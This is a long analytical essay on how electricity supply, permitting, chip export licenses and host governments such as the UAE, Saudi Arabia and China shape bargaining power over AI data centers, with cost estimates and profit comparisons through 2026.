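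A data center that switches to its own generators can keep serving customers, so neither power necessarily interrupts AI. Even without generators, a ten-hour cut would waste only about $8 million worth of chip time per gigawatt. A cut lasting months would be far more costly, but neither law lets officials impose one as a bargaining tactic. They would have to show an emergency and restore power when it ended. A legislature could pass a law allowing longer cuts for other reasons, and Texas utilities would already have the switches to carry them out. But the data center's owner would then have a strong incentive to sue, and other companies would have a strong incentive to build elsewhere.

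### Federal land and attempts to override local refusals

The Trump administration has mostly used its authority to help data center builders. In a July 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to shorten environmental reviews and offer federal land for data centers that need more than 100 MW or cost at least $500 million. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites for them, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory. The Justice Department has also supported xAI in the turbine lawsuit.

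Building on federal land helps data center developers because local zoning has much less force there, but they may still need a power line from a utility or an air permit from a state agency. On private land, they still need the county's permission even if federal review is faster.

State governments can override local ones. West Virginia, where developers plan the Monarch campus, passed a law in 2025 that prevents counties and towns from using zoning or noise rules against data centers the state has certified. Residents who want to stop such a project have to persuade the state. This helps builders while the state supports them, but one change in state policy could affect every site there.

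### Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore

National governments in smaller countries can exercise control that in America is split among many bodies. Ireland's grid operator effectively closed the Dublin area to new data centers for several years before the country adopted its rules on generation and storage in December 2025. Builders accepted the new obligations partly because they could not otherwise connect to the grid.

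In 2022 the Dutch government halted permits for data centers that cover more than 10 hectares and use more than 70 MW, and later restricted such data centers to parts of two municipalities in the north. Also in 2022, Meta abandoned plans for a large campus in Zeewolde. The town council had approved the project, but it needed state-owned land, and the upper house of parliament had asked the government to delay selling it.

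Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and then made companies compete for a small amount of capacity. In 2023 it chose four proposals totaling about 80 MW, based on their energy efficiency and expected contribution to the economy. A second round, opened in December 2025, offered at least 200 MW. Because Singapore is a city-state, the government that approves a data center can also arrange its land and power. Its approval is therefore worth more than an American county's, and companies accept stricter terms to get it. But Singapore can't ask for too much, because Johor, the Malaysian state just across the border, has also become a major data center location.

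### What governments have obtained

Nearly all the conditions concern the building and its effects on neighbors. They include the payment commitments in Ohio and Virginia and the Irish rules. Arshad reports that some American states, including Delaware, now also require data centers to supply their own power. Virginia's tax exemption normally requires an investment of $150 million and 50 new jobs, a small requirement for a project that costs billions.

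Data center operators can make promises quickly when a government threatens delay. Within a week of Abbott's audit order, operators including Skybox and Mara had committed to his standards, according to Patel's *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (2026). The threat was credible because the state controls the grid connection and operators would find it hard to replace Texas. The companies gave up little, though, because their own infrastructure costs them far less than a long delay.

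The questions in *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) give a good idea of what officials want. They cover subsidies, electricity, water, effects on neighbors such as noise and traffic, and who owns the project. None are about which models the data center will run, who will use them or how the developer tests them.

The clearest attempt to attach conditions to AI itself was an executive order that President Biden signed in January 2025. It offered developers leases on federal land for large data centers if they supplied clean power for the sites, met security standards and helped evaluate the national security risks of models developed there. Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any company had built on those terms. Some US chip export licenses do carry conditions about users and security, but the government's power there comes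 from controlling chips, not electricity.

It's hard to find a local or state permit with such a condition, partly because of legal limits. A zoning board has authority over land use, and a utility commission over rates and service. If a town demands money or land in return for a permit, the Supreme Court requires the demand to be related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A payment for a fire station can pass that test, but one for AI safety research probably couldn't.

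The applicant is often a landlord. It may not have a tenant yet, or it may have required local officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement about the project. A condition on the landlord wouldn't automatically bind the AI developer that rents the chips, and a county has no staff who could check a model. People at hearings mostly ask for lower bills, less noise and enough water, and an official would have trouble justifying to them a deal that gave those up for a model evaluation.

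### Why many vetoes don't amount to control

Suppose a data center needs five approvals at each site and has a 90% chance of getting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If the developer applies at three sites, the chance that at least one succeeds is 93%. Now suppose opposition cuts the chance of each approval to 75%. The chance of success at any one site falls to 24%, but a developer that applies at ten sites still has a 93% chance of succeeding at one or more.

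More opposition therefore makes companies spend more time and money on applications, some of which become phantom demand in the utilities' queues. It doesn't give the officials who refuse a say in how the companies develop AI. These officials also can't easily make a deal, because none of them can deliver the other four approvals. A county may win a concession in return for its zoning permit, and the state may then refuse the air permit a month later. A company that knows this won't offer the county much.

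Unlike independent refusals, a statewide moratorium blocks new data centers across a whole state at once, and a national one would block them across the country. Either would also let a single government offer to lift the ban if companies met its conditions, including conditions about AI. Governors and Congress could try this, but so far those who favor a pause have asked mainly for protection from data centers' costs. A national ban would leave existing data centers running and give companies a strong reason to build the next ones abroad.

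## Energy-rich countries as hosts

A developer that can't build fast enough at home may look for a country with plenty of electricity and a government that can approve sites quickly. The Gulf states offer both, and American companies have already agreed to build there. China adds more generating capacity than any other country but has too few advanced chips to make full use of it. If abundant electricity gives a country power over AI, the effect should be visible in the Gulf states and China.

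### What the Gulf has announced and built

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5 GW data center campus in Abu Dhabi. It would be the largest such site outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. The UAE's national security adviser, the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. The state therefore has much more direct control over this site than an American county has over a data center within its borders.

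Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund founded a similar company, Humain, in May 2025. Both countries have announced far more than they have built:

| | Planned | Status in late 2026 | Expected users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW, as the first part of the 5 GW campus | Under construction | OpenAI |
| Humain | 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034 | Some systems running, total not published | xAI, Nebius and others |

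The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE was due in 2026. On November 23, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site as under construction, and the satellite images it describes show two partly finished buildings with no computers running. Epoch AI expects the site to have 1,000 MW of IT power by early 2028. The Stargate campus in Abilene, where work began about a year earlier, already has 824 MW. Abundant energy hasn't made construction noticeably faster in Abu Dhabi than in Texas, though a war in the region probably explains part of the delay.

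At full capacity, the 5 GW campus could use up to a quarter as much electricity as the whole UAE uses now, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The UAE's only nuclear plant supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity today, so the country will probably need new power plants to serve the whole campus.

Humain is starting from a smaller base. Hancock (2026) reports in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* that all the data centers in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 467 MW in early 2026. Humain was serving customers with AMD chips by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. xAI plans a 500 MW data center with Humain, and Nebius has become the first customer for a large campus at Neom, a new development in the northwest, according to Arab News' *Nebius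 becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Another 50 MW will serve an American customer that Humain hasn't named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

### What American chip licenses allow

The Gulf states need American permission for the most advanced chips, and so far this has limited Humain more than electricity has. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42 and Humain (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Earlier on the day of the authorization, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

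Humain's latest plan with Nvidia puts about 27,000 chips in 84 MW, or 3.1 kW per chip. At that rate, 600,000 chips would need almost 1.9 GW, Humain's whole target for 2030. The 35,000 authorized chips would need about 110 MW, so even if Humain could buy all of them itself, the authorization covered only about 6% of its target.

Saudi Arabia is nevertheless preparing the electricity first. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that a state infrastructure fund agreed in November 2026 to lend Humain up to $667 million. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million is for chips that need 25 MW, and up to $373 million is for substations, lines and connections that could serve 1 GW. It interprets this as a bet that grid connections will become the bottleneck. A simpler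 explanation is that grid equipment is slow to arrive and comparatively cheap, so Humain loses little if the connection is ready before the chips are. The grid portion of the loan comes to $0.37 million per megawatt, about 1% of what investors paid per megawatt for Anthropic's Google chips.

Since July 10, 2026, the U.S. rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) has let UAE government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 import AI chips without a license. It gives the same right to eight American companies, including Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI. Everyone who receives or uses the chips must be approved under the rule, so the United States influences who the tenants are as well as how many chips arrive.

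The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses chip exports, decides otherwise. If the two companies haven't become American by then, they have to apply again. G42's executives have held preliminary talks with American companies about selling a majority stake, according to Hancock. Saudi Arabia doesn't yet have the UAE's status, and an analyst quoted in the same article thinks Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement.

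As host, the UAE has made most of the concessions in this deal. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centers. In July it reaffirmed a commitment to match its domestic AI investments with investments in the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule bases the UAE's new status on its military cooperation, its trade, its own export controls and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, and doesn't mention a need for the UAE's electricity.

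### If either side broke the deal

Suppose that in 2028 Stargate UAE is running at 1 GW, G42 owns the chips (which Epoch AI considers likely), and OpenAI rents them. In a dispute, the UAE could switch off the power or block OpenAI's access within hours. OpenAI would have to find 1 GW elsewhere or reduce its service, and it would worry about copies of its models on machines it no longer controlled.

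But G42 would lose its tenant. By the earlier estimate, leaving a gigawatt of chips idle wastes about $7 billion a year, and the chips' owner would bear that loss unless OpenAI had to keep paying. G42 also couldn't freely rent the chips to a Chinese company. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a data center anywhere in the world needs a license to supply large amounts of computing on advanced American chips to companies with headquarters in China, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule exempts only commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers. The UAE could use the chips for its own agencies and businesses, but they might not need a whole gigawatt.

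The United States could respond by stopping further chip shipments to the UAE. The installed chips would keep working, so this would hurt the UAE more slowly than a power cut would hurt OpenAI. However, if world capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year, a site with no new chips would lose more than two-thirds of its share of the total within a year. After about five years, its existing chips would need replacing. G42's approval lapses in 2027, so the United States could stop shipments then without announcing a punishment.

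The UAE's money may give it more influence than its electricity. In early November 2026, funds in the region were reportedly discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). OpenAI could replace them with other investors, but that is harder after a fall in AI shares. Similarly, Humain says its planned $10 billion venture fund will invest only in companies that agree to do part of their computing in Saudi data centers or establish a workforce in the kingdom. A startup may accept that condition to get the investment, but it would have no reason to accept it for the electricity alone.

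The two governments also do not fully control what happens. Some members of Congress want tighter chip controls in the annual defense bill, and a change of leadership at Nvidia in November gave them a new chance to push for these, Hancock reports. A Gulf host could therefore keep every promise and still receive fewer chips.

### Iranian attacks on data centers

Iran, which was not a party to these agreements, did the most damage to data centers in the Gulf in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, it fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. Iran's attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, The Straits Times reported. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and claimed to show its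 location. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran had already attacked.

The UAE is revising the plan for the 5 GW campus, according to six people familiar with the matter. Builders would finish the first gigawatt at the current site, with extra protection, and probably spread the rest across the country. Officials have considered air defenses, underground buildings and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

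Dispersing data centers would limit what one attack could destroy, but it gives up part of the Gulf's appeal, which was a very large site with one power supply and one landlord. Burying a data center also takes money and time. A developer that chose Abu Dhabi to get power a year early could lose that year to construction delays, or lose months of computing to an attack. It can reduce this risk by keeping spare capacity in other regions, which makes it less dependent on any one Gulf site.

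### China's electricity supply

China has the opposite problem to most American developers. By official counts, it added about 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with about 49 GW in the United States. These are rated capacities, which exaggerate what solar panels contribute, so the table separates solar from the rest, in gigawatts:

| Added in 2024 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
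| Total rated capacity | 429 | 49 |
| Solar, rated | 277 | 30 |
| Solar, average output | 39 | 7 |
| Batteries | Not included | 10 |
| All other sources | 152 | 9 |

The average outputs assume that Chinese panels produce about 14% of their rated capacity over a year and American ones 24%. Only China's total includes rooftop solar, so the two totals aren't perfectly comparable. Allowing for solar reduces both totals, but China still leads. China's lead is even larger among other sources, which in China are mostly wind and coal.

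The same pattern appears in consumption data, which don't depend on the rated capacity of power plants. China used about 630 TWh more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. That increase is nearly as much as Smith and colleagues expect all American data centers to use in 2030. China has to serve factories, homes and electric cars from the new supply, and much of its wind and solar power is far from the coastal cities. But companies can run many kinds of inference near the power plants, and China has done so in Inner Mongolia, a northern region rich in wind and coal.

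### Compute per megawatt at Horinger

One of these sites is the Horinger data center of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei opened the first AI building there in June 2025, twenty months after crews began clearing the land. By August 2026 the site had grown from 42 to 170 MW of IT power. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI inferred these dates from satellite images, partly from signs that the cooling fans were turning. It estimates the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

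Horinger has a small fraction of the computing capacity of the largest American sites. Its capacity is about 5.5% of the 1.475 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI earlier estimated for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI has since lowered its estimate of the site's power from 1,246 to 946 MW. If Colossus 2's computing capacity is lower in the same proportion, Horinger has about 7% as much.

The Abilene campus is a better comparison for efficiency because its power estimate hasn't changed in the same way. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which doesn't use Nvidia chips, is also a useful comparison. Epoch AI supplies the figures for both, and all three use IT power, so differences in cooling don't affect the result.

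| Site | Main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend | 170 MW | 81,000 | 476 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 |
| Abilene | Nvidia | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |

Abilene gets 2.6 times as much computing from each megawatt as Horinger. If Horinger's true ratio were 40% higher than the estimate, Abilene would still get almost twice as much. Most of the difference comes from the chips. Blablová and Rahman found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (July 2025) that Huawei's Ascend 910C did about half as many calculations per joule as Nvidia's B200. Horinger also has older 910B chips, which do even fewer per joule.

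H100-equivalents leave out memory bandwidth, so they somewhat understate how well Huawei's chips decode, because the 910C has nearly as much bandwidth as an H100. But Huawei's less mature software probably wastes more of the chips' rated speed.

### How far cheap power can help

Cheap electricity can cancel out Horinger's higher electricity use. For one H100-equivalent that runs all year:

electricity cost = 8,760 hours × price per MWh ÷ H100-equivalents per MW

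At $80 per MWh, this comes to about $570 a year at Abilene and $1,470 at Horinger, excluding cooling. Horinger would need a price of about $31 per MWh to match Abilene's bill. That is low, but a government that wanted to subsidize AI could provide it.

The cost of the chips is harder to overcome. Blablová and Rahman's figures imply that matching an H100's speed takes about $34,000 of Huawei's 910C chips or about $15,500 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Spread over five years, that is $6,800 a year for Huawei's chips and $3,100 for Nvidia's. Abilene's electricity raises the American total to about $3,700, so Horinger's computing would cost nearly twice as much even if its power were free. The chip prices are partly estimates and more than a year old, but Abilene's electricity bill would have to be several times larger to change the conclusion.

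Abundant power is more useful to China as a way around a physical limit, because it lets China use chips that an American company short of power would reject. Matching Abilene's computing capacity with equipment like Horinger's would take about 2,140 MW of IT power instead of 824. The extra 1,300 MW could take years to get in much of the United States, but it is about 0.3% of the capacity that China added in 2024.

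An energy-rich country still needs chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. At Horinger's ratio, Huawei's whole output for the year needs about 1.8 GW of IT power. Chips are by far the tighter limit, so once they are all running, another power plant adds no computing.

There is a hint of a chip shortage at Horinger. Epoch AI lowers its estimate for the site because racks in the surrounding district are reportedly about 76% occupied. A shortage would leave buildings partly empty, but new data centers also take time to fill.

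A shortage of high-bandwidth memory is the main reason Huawei can't make more AI chips. Chinese companies collected more than 10 million foreign stacks of this memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. In response, Huawei has designed one version of its newest chip, the Ascend 950, around slower memory. That version is meant for prefill, so the scarce fast memory can go to chips that do decoding. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

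China can also import chips, but the United States decides how many. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security moved license applications for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). China's spare electricity would become valuable for AI almost at once if the bureau approved large exports, but would stay unused for AI if it refused.

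### Could China gain later?

China's position could improve if its memory factories expand while American grid connections remain slow. In an optimistic case from Epoch AI, Chinese companies produce 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make between 12 and 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Electricity would not be an obstacle, because at Horinger's ratio 18 million would need 38 GW of IT power, a quarter of the capacity China added in 2024 from sources other than solar.

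Nvidia, though, could make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. If its output then stopped growing and only half of its new chips could be powered, Huawei's 15 million, the middle of the range, would equal 30% of the new Nvidia chips that could run, up from less than 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026. China would have gained a great deal without catching up. Even at 18 million, it would draw level only if more than 80% of Nvidia's chips went unused. If chip deliveries kept doubling every year, Nvidia's customers would have to wait an average of about two and a half years for power to leave that many chips unused, far longer than the few months that seem plausible today.

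Huawei's new chips may not improve efficiency much, either. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 351 MW and 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, or about 400 per megawatt, which is fewer than now. The building Epoch expects to open then will probably use Ascend 950 chips, which have faster memory than the 910C but calculate more slowly. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese memory would reach about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028. A bigger improvement could come in 2030, when Huawei plans to stack layers of logic, but Nvidia expects to do this two years earlier.

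A stronger China would also gain more as a competitor than as a host. Its electricity lets Chinese developers serve more customers once they have the chips, but it gives Beijing no direct leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic, whose data centers are elsewhere.

### Smaller hosts that ration power

Quebec has cheap hydropower and more applicants than it can serve. Since 2023, new customers who want 5 MW or more have needed the provincial government's approval, which depends partly on the economic benefits they promise. That November the government allocated 956 MW to 11 industrial projects, after companies had asked for many times as much. This rationing lets Quebec favor customers that bring jobs. But the whole allocation was smaller than the 1.2 GW planned for the eight buildings at Abilene, and a large AI developer that Quebec turns down can build in many other places.

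Malaysia has less freedom even in choosing customers. Its authorities can decide which data centers get electricity, but the American rule of November 2026 requires a license to send advanced chips there, as well as to Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Malaysia can therefore supply a local company with electricity but cannot ensure that it gets the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

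### When energy becomes leverage

A host has strong leverage from electricity if developers can't easily find the same power elsewhere, if the host can get chips, if it controls the site and if no other government can veto the arrangement. None of these five hosts meets all four conditions:

| Host | Hard to replace | Access to advanced chips | Control of the site | Free of a foreign license |
|---|---|---|---|---|
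| UAE | Not yet | Yes, with American approval | Yes, but exposed to attack | No |
| Saudi Arabia | Not yet | Limited | Yes, but exposed to attack | No |
| China | Not used by American developers | Too few | Yes | Only for its own chips |
| Quebec | No | Yes | Yes | For now |
| Malaysia | No | Mainly through American companies | Yes | No |

Control of the site is the easiest condition to meet and the least useful by itself, because every government has some control over what stands on its territory. The Gulf states' most serious weakness is their dependence on American export licenses for chips. If the UAE could offer a gigawatt of power one year earlier than any other site, the offer could be worth up to $7 billion to a developer. But the UAE would have to share that gain with Washington, which could demand investments, security conditions or a change in G42's ownership before approving the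 chip exports. A host with its own supply of competitive chips could keep much more of the gain. China is currently the only country with both large-scale chip design and ample spare electricity, but it still has too few chips.

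## Who gains bargaining power, and how much

A host with plenty of power can charge a company extra only up to the point where the company's next-best option becomes cheaper. That option may be another host, the company's own generators or a longer wait.

### How the next-best option limits the price

Take the data center that Newkirk and colleagues use as their main example, with 100,000 H100 chips and a design load of 131 MW. Suppose a host can supply grid power at an ordinary price of 6 cents per kWh, and the company could have its own generators running on the same day at 27 cents. The host can then add at most 21 cents to its price. At full load, that comes to:

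131,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.21 = $241 million a year

At $2.40 per chip-hour, the chips produce computing worth $2.1 billion a year. The host can take up to about 11% of that, because if it asks for more, the company will buy generators instead.

On-site power is often not ready on the same day, and then the host can ask for much more. Suppose the company's own generators would start a year after the host's connection. Without the host, the company loses $2.1 billion of computing in the first year, though it saves $70 million on grid power. In each of the next four years it pays $241 million more for electricity. Over the five years, the most the host can add is:

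$2.10 billion − $0.07 billion + (4 × $0.24 billion) = about $3.0 billion

This is equivalent to an extra 52 cents per kWh, almost nine times the ordinary price.

However, the company has to pay for its chips and building out of that rental value. At the earlier estimate of about $7 billion per gigawatt, this site's chips cost $0.9 billion a year. The building adds roughly $0.1 billion a year if the owner repays its cost with interest over 15 years. After these costs and grid power, the company has about $1 billion a year left for staff, repairs and profit. If it hasn't bought the chips yet, a year's delay costs it only that $1 billion, and the host's limit falls to about $2 billion. The $3.0 billion limit applies only if the chips are already in a warehouse. A developer should therefore settle terms with its host before ordering chips.

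The table gives the limit for other cases, over five years at full load and without discounting.

| The company's next-best option | Most the host can add |
|---|---|
| Another host with the same price and date | Nothing |
| Another host with the same date, 1 cent per kWh dearer | $57 million |
| On-site power on the same date | $1.2 billion |
| On-site power a year later, chips not yet bought | $2.0 billion |
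| On-site power a year later, chips already bought | $3.0 billion |
| None | About $5 billion, everything left after the site's main costs |

One equally good rival is enough to remove the host's whole premium, but only if the rival has spare power. If other developers would take everything the rival can supply, the company has to outbid them, and the price rises back toward the cost of on-site power.

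A ban on on-site power would help a host only if it covered a wide area, because a county that bans generators still has to compete with the next county. If a whole country banned them and the nearest host with spare power could deliver two years later at the same price, the first host could charge $2 billion (two years' worth of that $1 billion) if the company hadn't bought its chips.

Many companies are trying to keep open the option of generating power on site. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) puts planned on-site gas capacity for American data centers at 177 GW. But a threat to leave the grid is weaker the later the turbines will arrive, so the turbine shortage gives hosts back some of their leverage.

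A host will usually get less than these limits because it also loses something if the deal fails, such as tax revenue or a sale of electricity. If both sides are equally patient, they might split the difference, which would give the host about $120 million a year in the first example. A regulated utility can't collect even that, so the premium is more likely to go to unregulated sellers. A government can collect some of it through taxes.

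### Hold-up after construction

Once one side has spent money it can't get back, the other side can reopen the terms, which economists call hold-up. The economist Raymond Vernon described one version in 1971 as the "obsolescing bargain". A country offers a mining company generous terms to attract it, then raises taxes once the mine is running, because the company can't take the mine away.

A data center is less exposed to its host's demands than a mine, because the owner can move most of the chips and other equipment, which make up around 80% of its cost (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Suppose the host of the 131 MW site imposes a new tax when the chips have four years left. To move them, the owner would lose three months of computing, worth about $0.5 billion, and pay roughly another $0.5 billion for four years in a second building. The host can therefore take up to $250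 million a year before leaving becomes cheaper for the owner. If finding another building with power took a year, the limit would be about $600 million a year.

When the chips wear out, the owner can have their replacements delivered to any site, so leaving adds only the cost of a second building, about $0.1 billion a year. A host's leverage is therefore greatest just after the chips arrive and falls sharply when the owner is ready to replace them. A host that uses this leverage may also lose its next project, because other companies will see what happened, though this matters little to a town that doesn't want a second data center.

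A court or regulator can threaten a site that is already built, even if it seeks no payment. In July 2026, TMTPost's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* warned that a lawsuit seeking to shut down Colossus 2's gas turbines could endanger part of SpaceX's contract with Anthropic. Anthropic had no part in the decision to run the turbines, but it would lose computing capacity if a judge ordered them shut off.

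Utilities can also lose bargaining power after they build for a customer. A utility that spends $1.2 billion on upgrades for a 1 GW campus might recover the money over 40 years. Even if the customer must make minimum payments for the first 12 years, 70% of the cost, or $840 million, is still outstanding when that obligation ends. The customer can then threaten to leave unless it gets a discount. A regulator might well agree to one, because households could have to pay the rest if the customer left.

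This threat is weak now, since a utility with a long queue could give the connection to another customer. It would become serious in a slump, when many data centers might close at once and nobody would want their connections. Long contracts and collateral protect the utility best if it secures them while demand is still high.

Developers are vulnerable to both their suppliers and their customers. Anthropic's IPO prospectus lists seven infrastructure agreements that total $630 billion by Tully's count, and Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower total from the same filing, but either sum is many times Anthropic's current revenue. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If a rival released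 a better model, Anthropic could lose much of its revenue and still owe most of what it has committed to pay.

### What chip makers, cloud companies and developers earn

Profits give a rough idea of who has been able to charge well above cost. The table uses the companies' reported results in billions of dollars. The figures for Nvidia and AWS are about a year older than the others.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating income | Margin |
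|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | August–October 2025 | 57.0 | 36.0 | 63% |
| AWS | July–September 2025 | 33.0 | 11.4 | 35% |
| SpaceX | July–September 2026 | 14.6 | 2.8 | 19% |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 16.3 | 1.6 (adjusted) | 10% |

The comparison is imperfect because AWS sells much besides AI computing, and SpaceX's total includes rockets and the Starlink internet service. Anthropic's adjusted figure also excludes employees' share awards and other non-cash items. With these included, Tully reports, Anthropic lost $80 billion, mostly because of an accounting change in the value of its convertible notes. Still, Nvidia's margin is so much higher than the others that better accounting is unlikely to change the order. This fits the evidence that chips are scarcer than power, though Nvidia's margin also reflects its software and the fact that few rivals can match its chips.

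Infrastructure owners earn a lot of revenue but must also spend heavily. SpaceX's AI business, which includes renting computing to other companies, brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $2.56 billion in the second (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). In the same quarter, the whole company invested $19.6 billion, more than its total revenue. If demand for computing falls before the equipment has paid for itself, the owners could lose much of what they now seem to be gaining.

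In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion from customers and spent $5.6 billion on computing. That is about two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on computing, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. Anthropic can now pay more for computing, and its suppliers can see this in its prospectus.

Anthropic's profit is still sensitive to what its computing suppliers charge. Epoch AI put its computing costs in the first quarter at around $3 billion, which would make the total for the first half about $8.6 billion. A 19% increase in the price of computing would have wiped out the adjusted profit. Based on the earlier estimates for chips, buildings and power, electricity accounts for only about 8% of the cost of computing, so its price would have had to more than triple to have the same effect. Developers are therefore more vulnerable to price increases from the companies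 that rent them chips than from those that sell electricity.

### What power plants and utilities earn

Owners of existing power plants have gained from data centers, most visibly in PJM's capacity auctions, which set the daily price per megawatt that plants receive for being available at peak demand. For the year that began in June 2024, the price in most of the region was $28.92, or about $11 million over the year for each gigawatt of capacity that PJM can count on. For the year beginning in June 2027, it is $333.44, or about $122 million per gigawatt.

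In July 2026, PJM announced that it had bought 138,318 MW of capacity for 2028–29 (PJM, 2026). The price reached its legal maximum again, and the shortfall in reserves grew (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). PJM's market monitor attributed $6.3 billion of that auction's cost to data centers, along with nearly half of the combined $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

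The extra $6.3 billion is a little more than Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter. Much of it goes to owners of power plants that were running long before the AI boom. Households and ordinary businesses in PJM pay most of it, far more than AI developers do, so these payments are weak evidence that bargaining power has moved away from the developers.

The legal maximum also shows how quickly governments can limit such a gain. PJM adopted it after Pennsylvania's governor complained about the 2024 auction. Without the maximum, PJM calculates, the price for 2027–28 would have been about $530. Part of the remaining gain may come from PJM's rules rather than scarcity. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and they estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.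 They sell energy forecasts, and PJM may dispute their reconstruction. If they are right, correcting the model would take some of this money away from power plants even if data centers kept growing.

Long contracts with nuclear plants are a better measure of what technology companies themselves will pay for electricity. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so that its owner, Constellation, could restart it. Analysts at Jefferies estimated that Microsoft would pay more than $100 per MWh, perhaps twice the usual wholesale price. In 2025 Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW through 2042 from Talen Energy, which owns most of another Pennsylvania nuclear plant. Talen expected about $18 billion from the contract.

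If the ordinary price is $50 per MWh and a buyer pays $100, the owner of a 1 GW plant that runs all year earns an extra $438 million. That is a large gain for a power company but only about 6% of the yearly cost of a gigawatt of chips. In return, the buyer gets low-carbon electricity at a price fixed for decades.

The table puts the payments on one scale, in millions of dollars per gigawatt per year.

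| Who receives it | Payment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers | Price of the chips, spread over five years | 6,900 |
| Nuclear plant owner | Electricity at $100 per MWh | 876 |
| Power plant owner in PJM | Capacity payment at $333.44 per MW-day | 122 |
| Utility shareholders | First-year return on $1.2 billion of upgrades | 60 |

Only the last row is profit; the others are revenue before costs. Even if the nuclear plant cost nothing to run, its owner would earn far less per gigawatt than Nvidia would keep from the chips at its 2025 margin.

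### What Anthropic pays for Colossus

The clearest price for ready-to-use computing comes from Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which merged with xAI and now owns the Colossus data centers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 through May 2029 for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year and nearly $45 billion in total. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter that compares the two companies' filings, puts the number of chips at about 325,000.

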